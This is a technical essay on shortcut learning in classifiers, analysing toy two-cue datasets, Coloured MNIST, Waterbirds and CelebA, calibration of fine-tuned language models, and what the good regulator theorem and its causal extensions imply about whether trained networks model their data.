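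In the *perfect-shape* dataset, shape always predicts the label correctly and colour does so 90 per cent of the time. The best predictor ignores colour and has zero log-loss, and reversing the colours does not increase its loss. A network that makes mistakes on this dataset because of colour models its training data incorrectly, as Puli and colleagues' classifier did.

The data still don't force a network to ignore colour internally. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) analyses a linear classifier on such a dataset. As in Li's model, the classifier makes no mistakes as long as shape has more weight than colour. Multiplying all its weights by a large number then brings its log-loss as close to zero as you like, so it can match the best predictor almost perfectly while giving colour some weight. That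 weight can cause errors only if later inputs contain colour values more extreme than any in training.

In the *matched* dataset, both cues are always right, so two of the four combinations of shape and colour never occur. A model that follows either cue reaches a log-loss of zero, and the data don't determine which cue matters, as in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with equally good cues.

In a milder version of the noisy-shape case, the best predictor uses the shortcut only to adjust its confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works through an example where shape is right 90 per cent of the time and colour is right 77.5 per cent of the time on average. The best predictor always predicts the label that shape indicates, with a confidence of about 97 per cent when colour agrees and 72 per cent when it doesn't. Reversing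 colour makes its confidence wrong but leaves its accuracy at 90 per cent. The collapse to 10 per cent therefore requires the shortcut to be a stronger cue than shape, not just an informative one.

### Coloured MNIST

The best-known dataset with a noisy core feature is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Handwritten digits from the MNIST collection get one label if they are 0 to 4 and another if they are 5 to 9, and then a random 25 per cent of the labels are flipped. Each digit is coloured red or green. The colour matches the final label 80 per cent of the time in one half of the training data, 90 per cent in the other half, and only 10 per cent in the test data.

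Over the two halves together, colour is right 85 per cent of the time and the digit 75 per cent, so no rule can expect to beat 85 per cent on fresh training-type images. The best rule follows colour and scores 10 per cent on the test. Arjovsky and colleagues' ordinary network scored 87.4 per cent on the training data, which is above that ceiling and suggests that it had memorised some of the flipped labels. It scored 17.1 per cent on the test, which is better than the best rule. If we assume that the network always gave the shared answer when digit and colour agreed, it must have followed the digit in about 11 per cent of the disagreements. The network behind this famous failure would then score about 84 per cent on fresh training-type images, roughly one percentage point below the best rule.

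Colour is useful here because it depends on the label *after* the flip, so it carries information about which labels flipped. Label noise alone would not make it useful. If colour had instead matched the digit's original class 90 per cent of the time, it would still agree with the final label 70 per cent of the time, but it would tell anyone who could read the digit nothing more about the label. The best predictor would then ignore colour, despite the noise. Ahuja and colleagues make the same distinction when they call a core feature *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the feature is known, even if the label remains uncertain.

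*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant that removes colour's advantage by selecting which coloured digits to include instead of altering labels. The colours match the labels as often as in the original, but once the digit is known, colour adds no information about the label. A network that relies on colour is therefore a nearly accurate model of the original dataset but a clearly inaccurate model of the variant, even though the two would look much alike to a person.

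Arjovsky and colleagues' remedy, invariant risk minimisation, looks for an internal representation for which the same classifier is best in every part of the training data. The digit meets this condition because it is right 75 per cent of the time in both halves, whereas colour's reliability differs between them. Their network scored 70.8 per cent on the training data and 66.9 per cent on the test. It was much less faithful to the pooled training distribution than the ordinary network, but unlike that network, it was given information about which half each picture came from. So a dataset may contain evidence against a shortcut only if someone recorded where its examples came from.

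### Waterbirds, CelebA and human labels

Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people have fully informative core features, since people label what they see and the digit's colour doesn't affect their choice. The exception they allow is blurred pictures, where the labellers may go by the background, and the best predictor of their labels would then have to use the background too. Arjovsky and colleagues add that some labels don't come from the picture, as when an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy. The pooled pneumonia X-rays are closer to this second kind. Their labels came from reports, under different standards at the two hospitals, so the lungs alone couldn't determine them.

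Waterbirds is the standard benchmark for background shortcuts. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), its builders cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, so that 95 per cent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of landbirds over land. Puli and colleagues treat it as a perfect-shape dataset because the bird determines the label. That is nearly true, but *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and that some backgrounds already contained other birds. With both faults corrected, an ordinary network classified 80.8 per cent of images correctly in its worst combination of bird and background, compared with an earlier published figure of 60. The corrections may not explain the whole rise, since Puli and colleagues got about 70 per cent with ordinary training.

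On the corrected images, a method that uses the background labels during training and concentrates on the worst combination reached 89.3 per cent accuracy on that combination. Its average accuracy was 94.4 per cent, against 94.0 for the ordinary network. We should expect this if the bird determines the label, because closer attention to the bird would not then lower average accuracy. The result also means that the pictures contained information the ordinary network did not use.

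Puli and colleagues put CelebA, whose photographs of celebrities are labelled blond or non-blond, in the same group, but its labels are less certain. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the images, and they disagreed about blond hair on 101. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicates, in which the same photograph of a face appears twice with small edits. The blond label differed in 112 of the pairs (2.2 per cent), and about 7 per cent of the blond labels in these pairs belong to a face whose duplicate is labelled non-blond.

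Uncertain labels don't by themselves make gender useful, just as label noise didn't make colour useful. Gender helps only if the labellers' decisions in unclear cases correlated with it, for instance if they more readily called a dark-blond woman blond than a man with the same hair. Wu and colleagues didn't test this. The results that *MaskTune* collects may be a sign that gender helped. On CelebA, an ordinary network had the highest average accuracy, 95.6 per cent, and none of the methods designed to resist shortcuts exceeded 91.8. That differs from the corrected Waterbirds, though such methods can also lose accuracy for other reasons.

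| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut in training | Would the best predictor use the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digit, right 75% of the time | Colour, right 80% or 90% | Yes, and it would follow it |
| Coloured MNIST, variant with a fully informative digit | Digit | Colour, right 80% or 90% | No |
| Waterbirds | Bird, almost always right | Background, right 95% | Hardly at all |
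| Waterbirds-100% | Bird | Background, always right | The data can't say |
| CelebA | Hair, usually right | Gender | Perhaps, in doubtful pictures |
| Pooled pneumonia X-rays | Lungs, imperfect | Hospital | Yes |

Waterbirds-100%, one of the datasets used in *AIM* (2025), places every bird on its matching background. It differs from ordinary Waterbirds by only a few pictures, but whether relying on the background counts as an error depends on them. In the ordinary version, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, according to *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023).

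### Definitions that already take a side

Some definitions of a shortcut cover only datasets where the best predictor of the training data would use the shortcut. For example, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* requires a spurious feature to add information in training that the core feature lacks. Under that definition, learning a shortcut can never be an error about the training data.

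The definition also requires that the feature add no such information in deployment. Oddly, this means that colour in Coloured MNIST isn't spurious. Colour is right only 10 per cent of the time in the test data, so reversing it predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time. The digit leaves the label uncertain there too, so colour still adds information.

The paper's own problem fits the definition better. The task is to predict which of two search algorithms will do better at minimising a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly without changing their order doesn't affect how the algorithms behave. A model that used many features of the values explained 85 per cent of the variance in the results on ordinary test problems and 23 per cent on stretched ones. A model that used only features of the values' ranks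 explained 66 per cent on both. The sizes of the values evidently helped to predict the results on the original problems, even though the algorithms don't use them, so a good predictor for those problems would benefit from including them.

Other definitions need no extra information. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats the perfect-shape dataset, where core features are perfectly informative and spurious ones are not, as the canonical case. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) counts as a shortcut any pattern that predicts the label in training but is irrelevant to the target function. Its target depends on whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone, and a simpler cue also correlates with the label. The paper proves that the learner favors this cue when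 the correlation is as strong as possible. If the cue is then never wrong, the dataset is matched, and the theorem describes a preference of the learner rather than a misreading of the data. Quoting one paper's result about "shortcuts" to settle an argument about another's will often mean applying it to a different problem.

### Measuring fidelity

We can calculate how well four predictors would do on the noisy-shape dataset. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a predictor's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right.

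| Predictor | Accuracy | Log-loss (bits) | Calibration error | Accuracy with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, correctly weighed | 90% | 0.399 | 0 | 10% |
| Colour only, 90% confident | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 10% |
| Colour only, 99% confident | 90% | 0.677 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Shape only, 75% confident | 75% | 0.811 | 0 | 75% |

Only log-loss ranks all four predictors by how well they match the training distribution. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first three. Checking calibration exposes the overconfident predictor but not the two that each ignore a cue. Accuracy after the reversal is highest for the predictor with the worst log-loss.

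Log-loss is hard to interpret on real photographs because nobody knows its lowest possible value. A network with a loss of 0.5 bits might be far from the best predictor or very close to it. If another predictor does better on the same fresh data, that proves the network misfits, but failing to find a better predictor is only weak evidence that it fits well. The fresh data must also come from the training distribution. The usual Waterbirds test set doesn't, because it shows each type of bird equally often on land and water backgrounds. Measuring fidelity with it requires weighting the results by how common each combination of bird and background is in training.

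A network with high average accuracy can also fit a rare group badly. Blond men appear in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, or 0.85 per cent. The ordinary network with 95.6 per cent average accuracy classified only 47.2 per cent of blond men correctly. If they are equally rare in the test images, those mistakes account for less than half a percentage point of its overall error.

This is why researchers look at pictures where the cues disagree, and often report accuracy on the worst group. But what counts as a good score depends on the dataset. The best predictor gets all of these pictures right if shape always matches the label. When shape is noisy, it misclassifies every picture in which shape points to the true class and colour to the wrong one, so a network that did well on that group would be giving shape more weight than the data justify. Low worst-group accuracy is therefore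 evidence of misfit only if we already know that the core feature determines the label, or nearly does.

To find out, we can ask how much the shortcut S adds once the core feature C is known. The natural measure is the amount by which it lowers the best possible log-loss:

I(Y; S | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, S)

For colour, this is 0.811 − 0.399 = 0.412 bits in the noisy-shape dataset and zero in the other two. A positive value means the best predictor uses the shortcut.

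*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a slightly different measure of how spurious a dataset is. It splits the information two features give about a label into the part both contain (redundant), the part only one contains (unique), and the part that appears only when the two are combined (synergistic). The measure is the shortcut's unique information, which is the smallest value I(Y; S | C) can take across all joint distributions that preserve each feature's own relation to the label. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) uses the same decomposition and proves that the shortcut's unique information is zero whenever the core feature is fully informative.

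The converse fails, because a shortcut can score zero on Halder and colleagues' measure, unique information, even when the best predictor would use it. In the noisy-shape dataset, colour's unique information is 0.342 bits and the synergistic part is 0.070 bits. If we swap the reliabilities, so that shape is right 90 per cent of the time and colour 75 per cent, colour's unique information drops to zero, because randomly corrupting shape would give an equally good cue. Yet colour still lowers the best log-loss from 0.469 to 0.399, because it makes its mistakes on different pictures from shape.

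They also report that the background in Waterbirds has far more unique information about the label than the bird has information of any kind. If the bird determines the label, the background's true unique information must be zero. The discrepancy probably comes from their estimation method, which compresses each image with a network trained to reconstruct it, then sorts the results into clusters. This encoding preserves the difference between a lake and a forest more readily than the difference between a gull's beak and a crow's. The estimate may help show which cue is easier to extract, but it doesn't show that the background adds information to a clear view of the bird.

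### Shortcuts and the calibration of language models

Good calibration sounds like a sign that a model has understood its task, but in the table above a predictor that looks only at colour can be perfectly calibrated. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART, all small by current standards), each further trained on eight tasks such as sorting news by topic. They scored how strongly each word w goes with each label y in a dataset by

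p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

and took the top 5 per cent of words for each label. A prediction counted as shortcut-based if the three words that influenced it most were in the list for the label the model chose.

By this measure, more than half of the predictions were shortcut-based for every model on every task. Bihani and Rayz conclude that the better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results don't show this on every task. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, BERT's predictions were shortcut-based more often than BART's (67 against 54 per cent), and its calibration error was lower (0.11 against 0.22). On TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, BERT's predictions were again shortcut-based more often (97 against 91 per cent), but its calibration error was much higher (0.39 against 0.02).

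Some of the calibration figures are also hard to believe. On SST-2, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, DeBERTa's results imply an F1 score (a measure close to accuracy here) of about 95 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.47. A model choosing between two labels is always at least 50 per cent confident in its choice, so an error that large would require it to be right nearly every time with confidence close to 50 per cent. Bihani and Rayz may have used the probability of one fixed label as the confidence, which would inflate the error on all four of their two-label tasks, including CoLA.

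The larger problem is the definition of a shortcut. The formula counts any word that predicts the label in the dataset as a shortcut, whatever the word means, so both "awesome" in a favourable review and an exclamation mark qualify. The best predictor of the dataset would also rely on such words and would be perfectly calibrated, so it is not a paradox for a model to rely heavily on them and be well calibrated.

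Bihani and Rayz give examples of cue words misleading a model. One model filed a story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" under business instead of world news. But we can't tell from a single mistake whether the model gave "oil" too much weight, since most stories that mention oil may well be business stories. To find out, one would have to collect new stories in which "oil" and "president" suggest different labels, and compare the model's probabilities with how often each label is correct.

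## What the good regulator theorem proves about a dataset

According to the argument from selection, a system that performs well must contain a model of whatever it deals with. The argument's classic support is Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, which implies almost nothing about either of the two-cue datasets. A network does best by following colour in the noisy-shape dataset, but makes avoidable mistakes if it does so in the perfect-shape dataset. A later repair of the theorem implies more about these datasets, but what it implies depends on how one scores the network.

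### The theorem

The proof concerns a system whose state s varies at random with fixed probabilities p(s). A regulator gives a response r, and the state and response determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird and the gun belong to the system, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. The probabilities of each response in each state, p(r | s), fully describe the regulator's behavior.

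At first they call regulation good if the outcome always falls in a set of good events, such as hits. For the proof they switch to a criterion that doesn't mention which outcomes are good. The best regulator is now the one that gives the outcome the lowest entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally common. Conant and Ashby prefer entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

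The main step in the proof is a lemma that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose it sometimes gave r₁, leading to z₁, and sometimes r₂, leading to a different outcome z₂. Shifting some probability to the response that leads to the more common outcome would always lower the entropy, so the regulator can't have been optimal.

The lemma allows random choice between responses that have the same effect. Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity and remove it by picking one response for each state, which leaves a fixed function h from states to responses. The theorem is only that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They say that other optimal regulators may not be models in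 this sense, but that all of those are unnecessarily complex.

Conant and Ashby knew that their theorem depended heavily on the meaning of "model". Before stating it, they tried several definitions, starting with one that fits a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They even remarked that it might seem possible to make a claim like theirs true just by adjusting the definitions.

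### A dataset in the system's place

To apply the theorem to a classifier, let the state be a picture and its label, drawn from the dataset. The response is the label the classifier predicts, and the outcome is "right" or "wrong".

The regulator in the proof has access to the whole state, which here includes the label, so an optimal regulator can repeat the label. The outcome is then always "right", so its entropy is zero, and the response is a function of the state. This regulator therefore counts as a model of the dataset even though it never uses the pictures.

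A real classifier receives only the picture, but if it always gives the same answer to the same picture, it is still a function of the state that ignores the label. The two-cue datasets have at most four kinds of picture, one for each combination of shape and colour. With two possible answers for each kind, there are 16 fixed rules, including one that follows shape, one that follows colour, and two that give the same answer to every picture. All 16 are "models" in Conant and Ashby's sense, and the only classifiers that aren't are those that sometimes answer at random.

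The entropy criterion also doesn't distinguish a classifier that is always wrong from one that is always right, because both have an outcome entropy of zero. The lemma doesn't help, because by the lemma entropy falls when the more common outcome becomes more common, whether that outcome is right or wrong. A classifier that is wrong on nine tenths of the examples and tosses a coin for the rest can lower its entropy by getting those wrong too.

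On the noisy-shape dataset, the outcome entropy is 0.469 bits for the colour rule and 0.811 bits for the shape rule. Reversing the colours cuts the colour rule's accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent, the kind of drop that leads people to call shortcut learning a failure. Its entropy stays at 0.469 bits, however, because the formula contains the same two probabilities in the other order. By this measure, the shortcut learner regulates the reversed data exactly as well as the training data, and better than the shape rule regulates either.

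### Wentworth's criticisms

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper. Wentworth objects that their notion of a model is too weak, because a regulator that only passed on the state it received would count as a model, however complicated the system. The label-copying classifier does the same thing. Wentworth also objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly, which Conant and Ashby's original problem does not assume.

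Wentworth treats the entropy criterion as a matter of choice, but a reader of the post objected that a regulator could score well by reliably bringing about something terrible. Wentworth replied that one can choose the outcome so that a worse result is also a more random one. Suppose, for example, that somebody tosses ten coins after every wrong answer, and that the outcome includes how they land. An always-wrong classifier then has an outcome entropy of ten bits, while an always-right one still has zero. Wentworth conceded that the 1970 proof doesn't cover this construction. (The proof needs the state and the response to fix the outcome completely.)

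The assumption of perfect knowledge is easier to remove. Suppose the regulator sees only some evidence x about the state s. Wentworth shows that if it gets the highest possible expected score and never varies its response needlessly, then it responds the same way to any two pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities p(s | x). *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the corresponding result for entropy and allows chance to affect the outcome.

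Entropy is harder to handle because the best answer to one picture can depend on the answers to others. A classifier for the noisy-shape dataset might name the class that neither cue points to whenever shape and colour agree. If it follows colour on the remaining pictures, it is right 25 per cent of the time overall and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If it opposes colour there too, it is right only 10 per cent of the time overall, and the entropy falls to 0.469 bits.

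With x as the picture and s as the label, these versions describe something more like a real classifier. In the perfect-shape dataset, p(s | x) depends only on shape, so the ideal classifier must give the same answer to two pictures that differ only in colour. Puli and colleagues' classifier violates the corresponding constraint on their data, but it isn't optimal either, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the noisy-shape dataset, the first class has a different probability for each of the four kinds of picture: 27/28, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/28. No two kinds have to get the same answer, so the constraint excludes none of the 16 rules. Only minimising the entropy excludes any, and it leaves two: always naming the class that colour indicates, or always naming the other one.

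This suggests that shortcuts neither confirm nor refute the theorem. A network that relies on a shortcut doesn't refute it, because the network's fixed answers satisfy the definition of a model. It doesn't confirm the theorem either, because a network that relied on the core feature, or one that answered "no pneumonia" to every X-ray, would also satisfy the definition. Failure after a distribution shift isn't evidence against the theorem, because Conant and Ashby hold p(s) fixed and say that the mapping must change when the statistics do. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also points out that results of this kind concern behaviour, so they require only that a regulator's internal structure produce the right responses.

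### What a regulator has to store

Wentworth's main result does concern the regulator's internal structure. The regulator first receives evidence x and keeps a summary m of it. It then receives a further input t, which determines the "game" it is playing, that is, how the outcome will depend on the state and the response. The regulator has to respond using only m and t.

Wentworth assumes that the regulator responds optimally in every game and, given that, stores as little information as possible. The games must also be varied enough that whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities for the state, the optimal responses to them differ in at least one game. Under these conditions, the summary must contain exactly the distribution p(s | x), in some encoding.

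The proof is short. If two pieces of evidence imply the same distribution, they call for the same response in every game, and a summary that distinguished them would waste storage. If they imply different distributions, then some game calls for different responses, and a regulator whose summary was the same for both would play that game badly. (To keep the proof simple, Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal strategy.)

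A doctor writing a note about an X-ray is in a similar position. If colleagues will only ask whether the patient needs surgery today, one word is enough. If they may ask anything about the patient's lungs, the note has to include everything the X-ray shows about the lungs, but it can still leave out the scanner's brand. The second note is a model in a much more ordinary sense than Conant and Ashby's mapping, and it has to be one because the doctor doesn't know what the questions will be.

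### The smallest summary of a two-cue picture

Wentworth doesn't discuss shortcuts, but we can apply the result to them. Let x be a picture from the noisy-shape dataset and s its class. The summary is whatever information about the picture the network keeps until it answers.

Suppose there is only one game, naming the class, and only accuracy counts. The best answer always follows colour, so the smallest summary that permits optimal play is the colour alone, which takes one bit. Storing the whole distribution p(s | x) would take 1.88 bits on average, because the summary would also have to record whether shape agrees with colour, which never changes the answer. **The network that relies entirely on the shortcut is therefore the ideal regulator.** It has to discard the shape to meet the requirement of minimal storage. Wentworth's conclusion doesn't hold here because there are too few games.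 In this one, probabilities of 27/28 and 3/4 call for the same answer.

Under log-loss, the summary has to keep both cues even without a second game. The response is now a probability, and the best response is the true probability, which differs for each of the four kinds of picture.

A second game can do the same even if the responses are plain labels. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses five, and the network may decline to answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above 5/6, so the network should answer when the cues agree and otherwise decline. If it may face either this game or the original one, it needs both shape and colour.

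In another possible second game, the colours may be scrambled. The network receives a signal showing whether the picture's colour is informative, as in training, or random, but only after it has stored its summary. It should use colour in the first case and shape in the second, so its summary must again contain both. Fitting this into Wentworth's set-up requires a state that includes two answers, one for each case. The "system" is then no longer just the training distribution, which contains no scrambled pictures.

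The smallest optimal summaries for the three two-cue datasets are:

| Dataset | Accuracy only | Log-loss | Accuracy, with colours sometimes scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy shape | Colour | Shape and colour | Shape and colour |
| Perfect shape | Shape | Shape | Shape |
| Matched | Either cue | Either cue | Shape |

Wentworth's conditions are stricter than requiring a network to give the right probabilities. In the perfect-shape dataset, a network that stored colour as well as shape would store about 0.47 bits more than they allow. The conditions would also exclude the linear classifier that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, which can come arbitrarily close to the best predictor while still giving colour some weight.

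Ordinary training doesn't strictly minimise storage, so these summaries aren't predictions of what a real network will contain. They also depend on Wentworth's choice to put performance first and minimising storage second. Suppose instead that training penalised each stored bit. Dropping shape from the noisy-shape summary saves 0.88 bits of storage and raises the log-loss by 0.07 bits. So even under log-loss, a network that could only keep or drop shape, the core feature, would do better to drop it once the penalty exceeded about 0.08 bits of log-loss per stored bit.

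Another mismatch is that an ordinary classifier receives its whole input at once and always plays the same game, so it's not clear where the two rounds of information would come from.

### The training set as evidence

A reader of Wentworth's post proposed that training and use are the two rounds, with the training set as the first evidence and the network's weights as the summary. Training encodes information from the dataset in the weights, and the network then classifies new images without using the dataset again. If it does this optimally, everything about the system matters for the task, and the weights contain nothing superfluous, then the weights must contain exactly the information the dataset contains about the system. The reader concluded that networks trained on data from the world will encode information about the world.

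Wentworth agreed that a training set could play this part but corrected some of the details. The system should be whatever we want the network to predict. The weights will contain what the dataset reveals about the system, which may be much less than there is to know. The network needs to store a difference in the system only if it changes the best strategy, so it isn't enough for every aspect of the system to be relevant in some way. The reader replied that the theorem seemed to require the evidence to determine the state, which a training set doesn't do for future images. Wentworth answered that this was Conant and Ashby's assumption and that the repaired version drops it.

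Conant and Ashby didn't settle what counts as "the system", which is the crucial question for shortcuts. For the pneumonia network, at least three things could qualify.

Suppose the system is pneumonia as it occurs in patients everywhere. A later X-ray may then come from Indiana, and the ideal weights would hold all the information in the pool about diseased lungs in general. A network that relies on the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH falls well short of that ideal.

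If the system consists of further draws from the pool, every later X-ray comes from one of those two hospitals. The weights that minimize log-loss then have to encode how the label depends on the hospital, because the lungs alone don't determine the label.

The system could also be just the training sample. If the later images repeat the training images, memorising their labels is optimal. The reader noted that the later inputs usually need to be new, since otherwise the weights could store ready-made answers. But training mostly reuses its images, often many times.

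The ideal weights differ in the last two cases. Shape and colour leave 0.399 bits of uncertainty about each label in the noisy-shape dataset. If small details make each picture recognisable, weights can label a sample of 1,000 pictures perfectly, but they must hold at least 399 bits of information about the labels to do so. To give the most likely label for new pictures, the weights need only single out one of the 16 rules, which takes at most four bits. Puli and colleagues' classifier labelled its training pictures correctly by memorising the exceptions, which was a poor solution for labelling new pictures.

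We can't use Wentworth's theorem to choose between these systems, because it only derives what follows from optimal performance. The choice depends on which performance training rewards. The pneumonia network was trained to perform well on the pool, so the pool is the only system for which we have any reason to expect it to be near-optimal. The claim that its weights encode information about the world is then true in the limited sense that the labelling habits of two American hospitals are facts about the world.

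Another reader came close to this point, saying that a network stores information about the aspects of the system that have mattered to its performance so far in training, and that how much it stores depends on how varied the training data are. Wentworth called this basically correct, but added that applying the theorem to a particular network would still require deciding carefully what the system, summary, inputs and outcome are.

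Even if the pool is the system, the ideal weights model only part of it. The only task for each new X-ray is to estimate how probable its label is, so the smallest optimal weights encode p(y | x) for the images that can occur, and nothing more about p(x). The repaired theorem therefore leads to the same limited conclusion as the experiments with non-robust features.

### Other definitions of a model

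Some later work keeps the aim of Conant and Ashby's theorem but changes what "model" means. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures success by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if the record of what happens is simpler with the regulator switched on than with it switched off, and the difference is the gap Δ. The regulator contains a model if its own program and the world's share information, so that knowing one shortens the description of the other. Ruffini proves that, given the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times

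2^(M − Δ)

where M is the number of bits they share, and infers that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that they share little.

A classifier shows why this inference is doubtful. Suppose the record lists which of a million noisy-shape pictures the classifier gets right. If the classifier always gives the same answer, the record is as random as a million coin tosses and takes about a million bits. If it follows the colour rule, the record takes about 469,000 bits, so the gap is about 531,000. But a program that follows colour might be only a few hundred bits long, and it can't share more information with the pictures than it contains. Ruffini's bound applies to each pair of program and picture sequence separately. The same short program would succeed on vast numbers of possible sequences, and their combined probability needn't be small. Like entropy, compression also fails to distinguish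 a classifier that is 90 per cent wrong from one that is 90 per cent right, because their records are equally easy to compress.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, don't infer a model from successful prediction. They point out that a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing anything we would want to call a model of the game. They also doubt that Conant and Ashby's theorem is of much immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice. They define a network as containing a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activations to a simplified description of the world behind the data. To exclude trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function of the raw input wouldn't give the same description,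 and "emergent" only if a simple function of the output wouldn't.

The one-bit summary of the noisy-shape dataset fails both conditions. If the colours are red and green, a linear function of the pixels can tell them apart, and every answer from a network that classifies by colour reveals the colour. So the ideal regulator for accuracy on that dataset needs no learned or emergent world model.

By contrast, Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, simple or not. Their agent has an internal state that determines its actions and changes with what it senses. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the *good set*. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of combinations that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

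The observer can use this set to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in a given state, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and observation they include every environment state that the earlier beliefs and the new observation allow. They may also include others, as if the agent had forgotten something. The beliefs also always imply that the agent is currently succeeding.

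Such a model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state and succeeds just by being there. An observer can say that it believes the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but there is little point in attributing a belief that never changes. Attributing beliefs to a detective is informative because they change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to separate the trivial parts of a model from the rest. They also stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and that different observers may attribute different models to the same agent.

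Suppose a network uses colour as a shortcut on the matched dataset, where, say, every circle is red and every square is green, and suppose the good set requires the right answer. The network is always right on this dataset, so it is a good regulator. After the network sees a red circle, the theorem permits an observer to attribute to it the belief that the picture is red. Since every red picture in the dataset is a circle, the theorem also permits the observer to attribute to it the belief that the picture is a circle, even though the network would respond in the same way to a red square.

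The same network makes mistakes on the noisy-shape dataset, so it isn't a good regulator with this good set, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the observer counts an answer as good whenever it matches the colour, the network succeeds every time and so has a model of the colours. The failure reading and the dataset reading of the pneumonia network also differ over what counts as success, and Virgo and colleagues' theorem leaves that choice to the observer.

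## What kinds of test require a model of more than the dataset

A network can do well on its training distribution with a model that captures very little of it, as the two-cue datasets show. This is harder if the network must also do well after the distribution changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a predictor that performs well under a large enough range of changes must encode an approximately correct model of the causes behind its data. They present this result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

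### Interventions on the source of the data

Richens and Everitt draw a prediction task as a diagram with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, such as an image's features and its true label. A decision node stands for the predicted label, with arrows from whatever the predictor can observe. A utility node stands for the score, which depends on the prediction and the true label. The chance nodes and the arrows between them form a *causal Bayesian network*, which gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. In one of their diagrams, the arrow runs from the label to the features, as when a disease produces shadows on an X-ray.

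A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. It might fix the variable at one value, shift it by a constant or reverse it. A mixture applies different interventions with chosen probabilities. The predictor's *regret* after a change is the difference between the best expected score available and the score it gets.

Theorem 1 assumes that we know the best prediction rule for each possible mixture of local interventions. For almost all tasks, these rules together determine every arrow and probability among the variables that directly or indirectly affect the score. Theorem 2 allows for imperfect predictors whose regret never exceeds δ. Their rules determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. This model may omit weak causal links. Both theorems assume that predictions don't affect the data and that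 no single rule is best for every distribution.

The proof looks for the point at which the predictor's answer changes. Take the noisy-shape pictures, where colour is right 90 per cent of the time, and let red go with class A and green with class B. Hide the shape, so that the classifier sees only the colour, and mix in some staged pictures that show class A in green. The classifier knows what share q of the pictures are staged. While q is small, the best answer to a green picture is still B. It changes to A when

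q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.45(1 − q)

because 5 per cent of the ordinary pictures are green and of class A, and 45 per cent are green and of class B. That happens at q = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If colour were right only 75 per cent of the time, the answer would change at 20 per cent. An observer who knows that the classes are equally common can therefore calculate colour's reliability from the classifier's answers alone. Other interventions supply the remaining probabilities and the directions of the arrows.

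Suppose the class determines both shape and colour. We can compare a classifier that uses only colour with one that uses both cues.

| Change to the pictures | Colour only, unaware of the change | Colour only, aware of it | Both cues, aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Red and green swapped | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Every picture made red | 50% | 50% | 75% |

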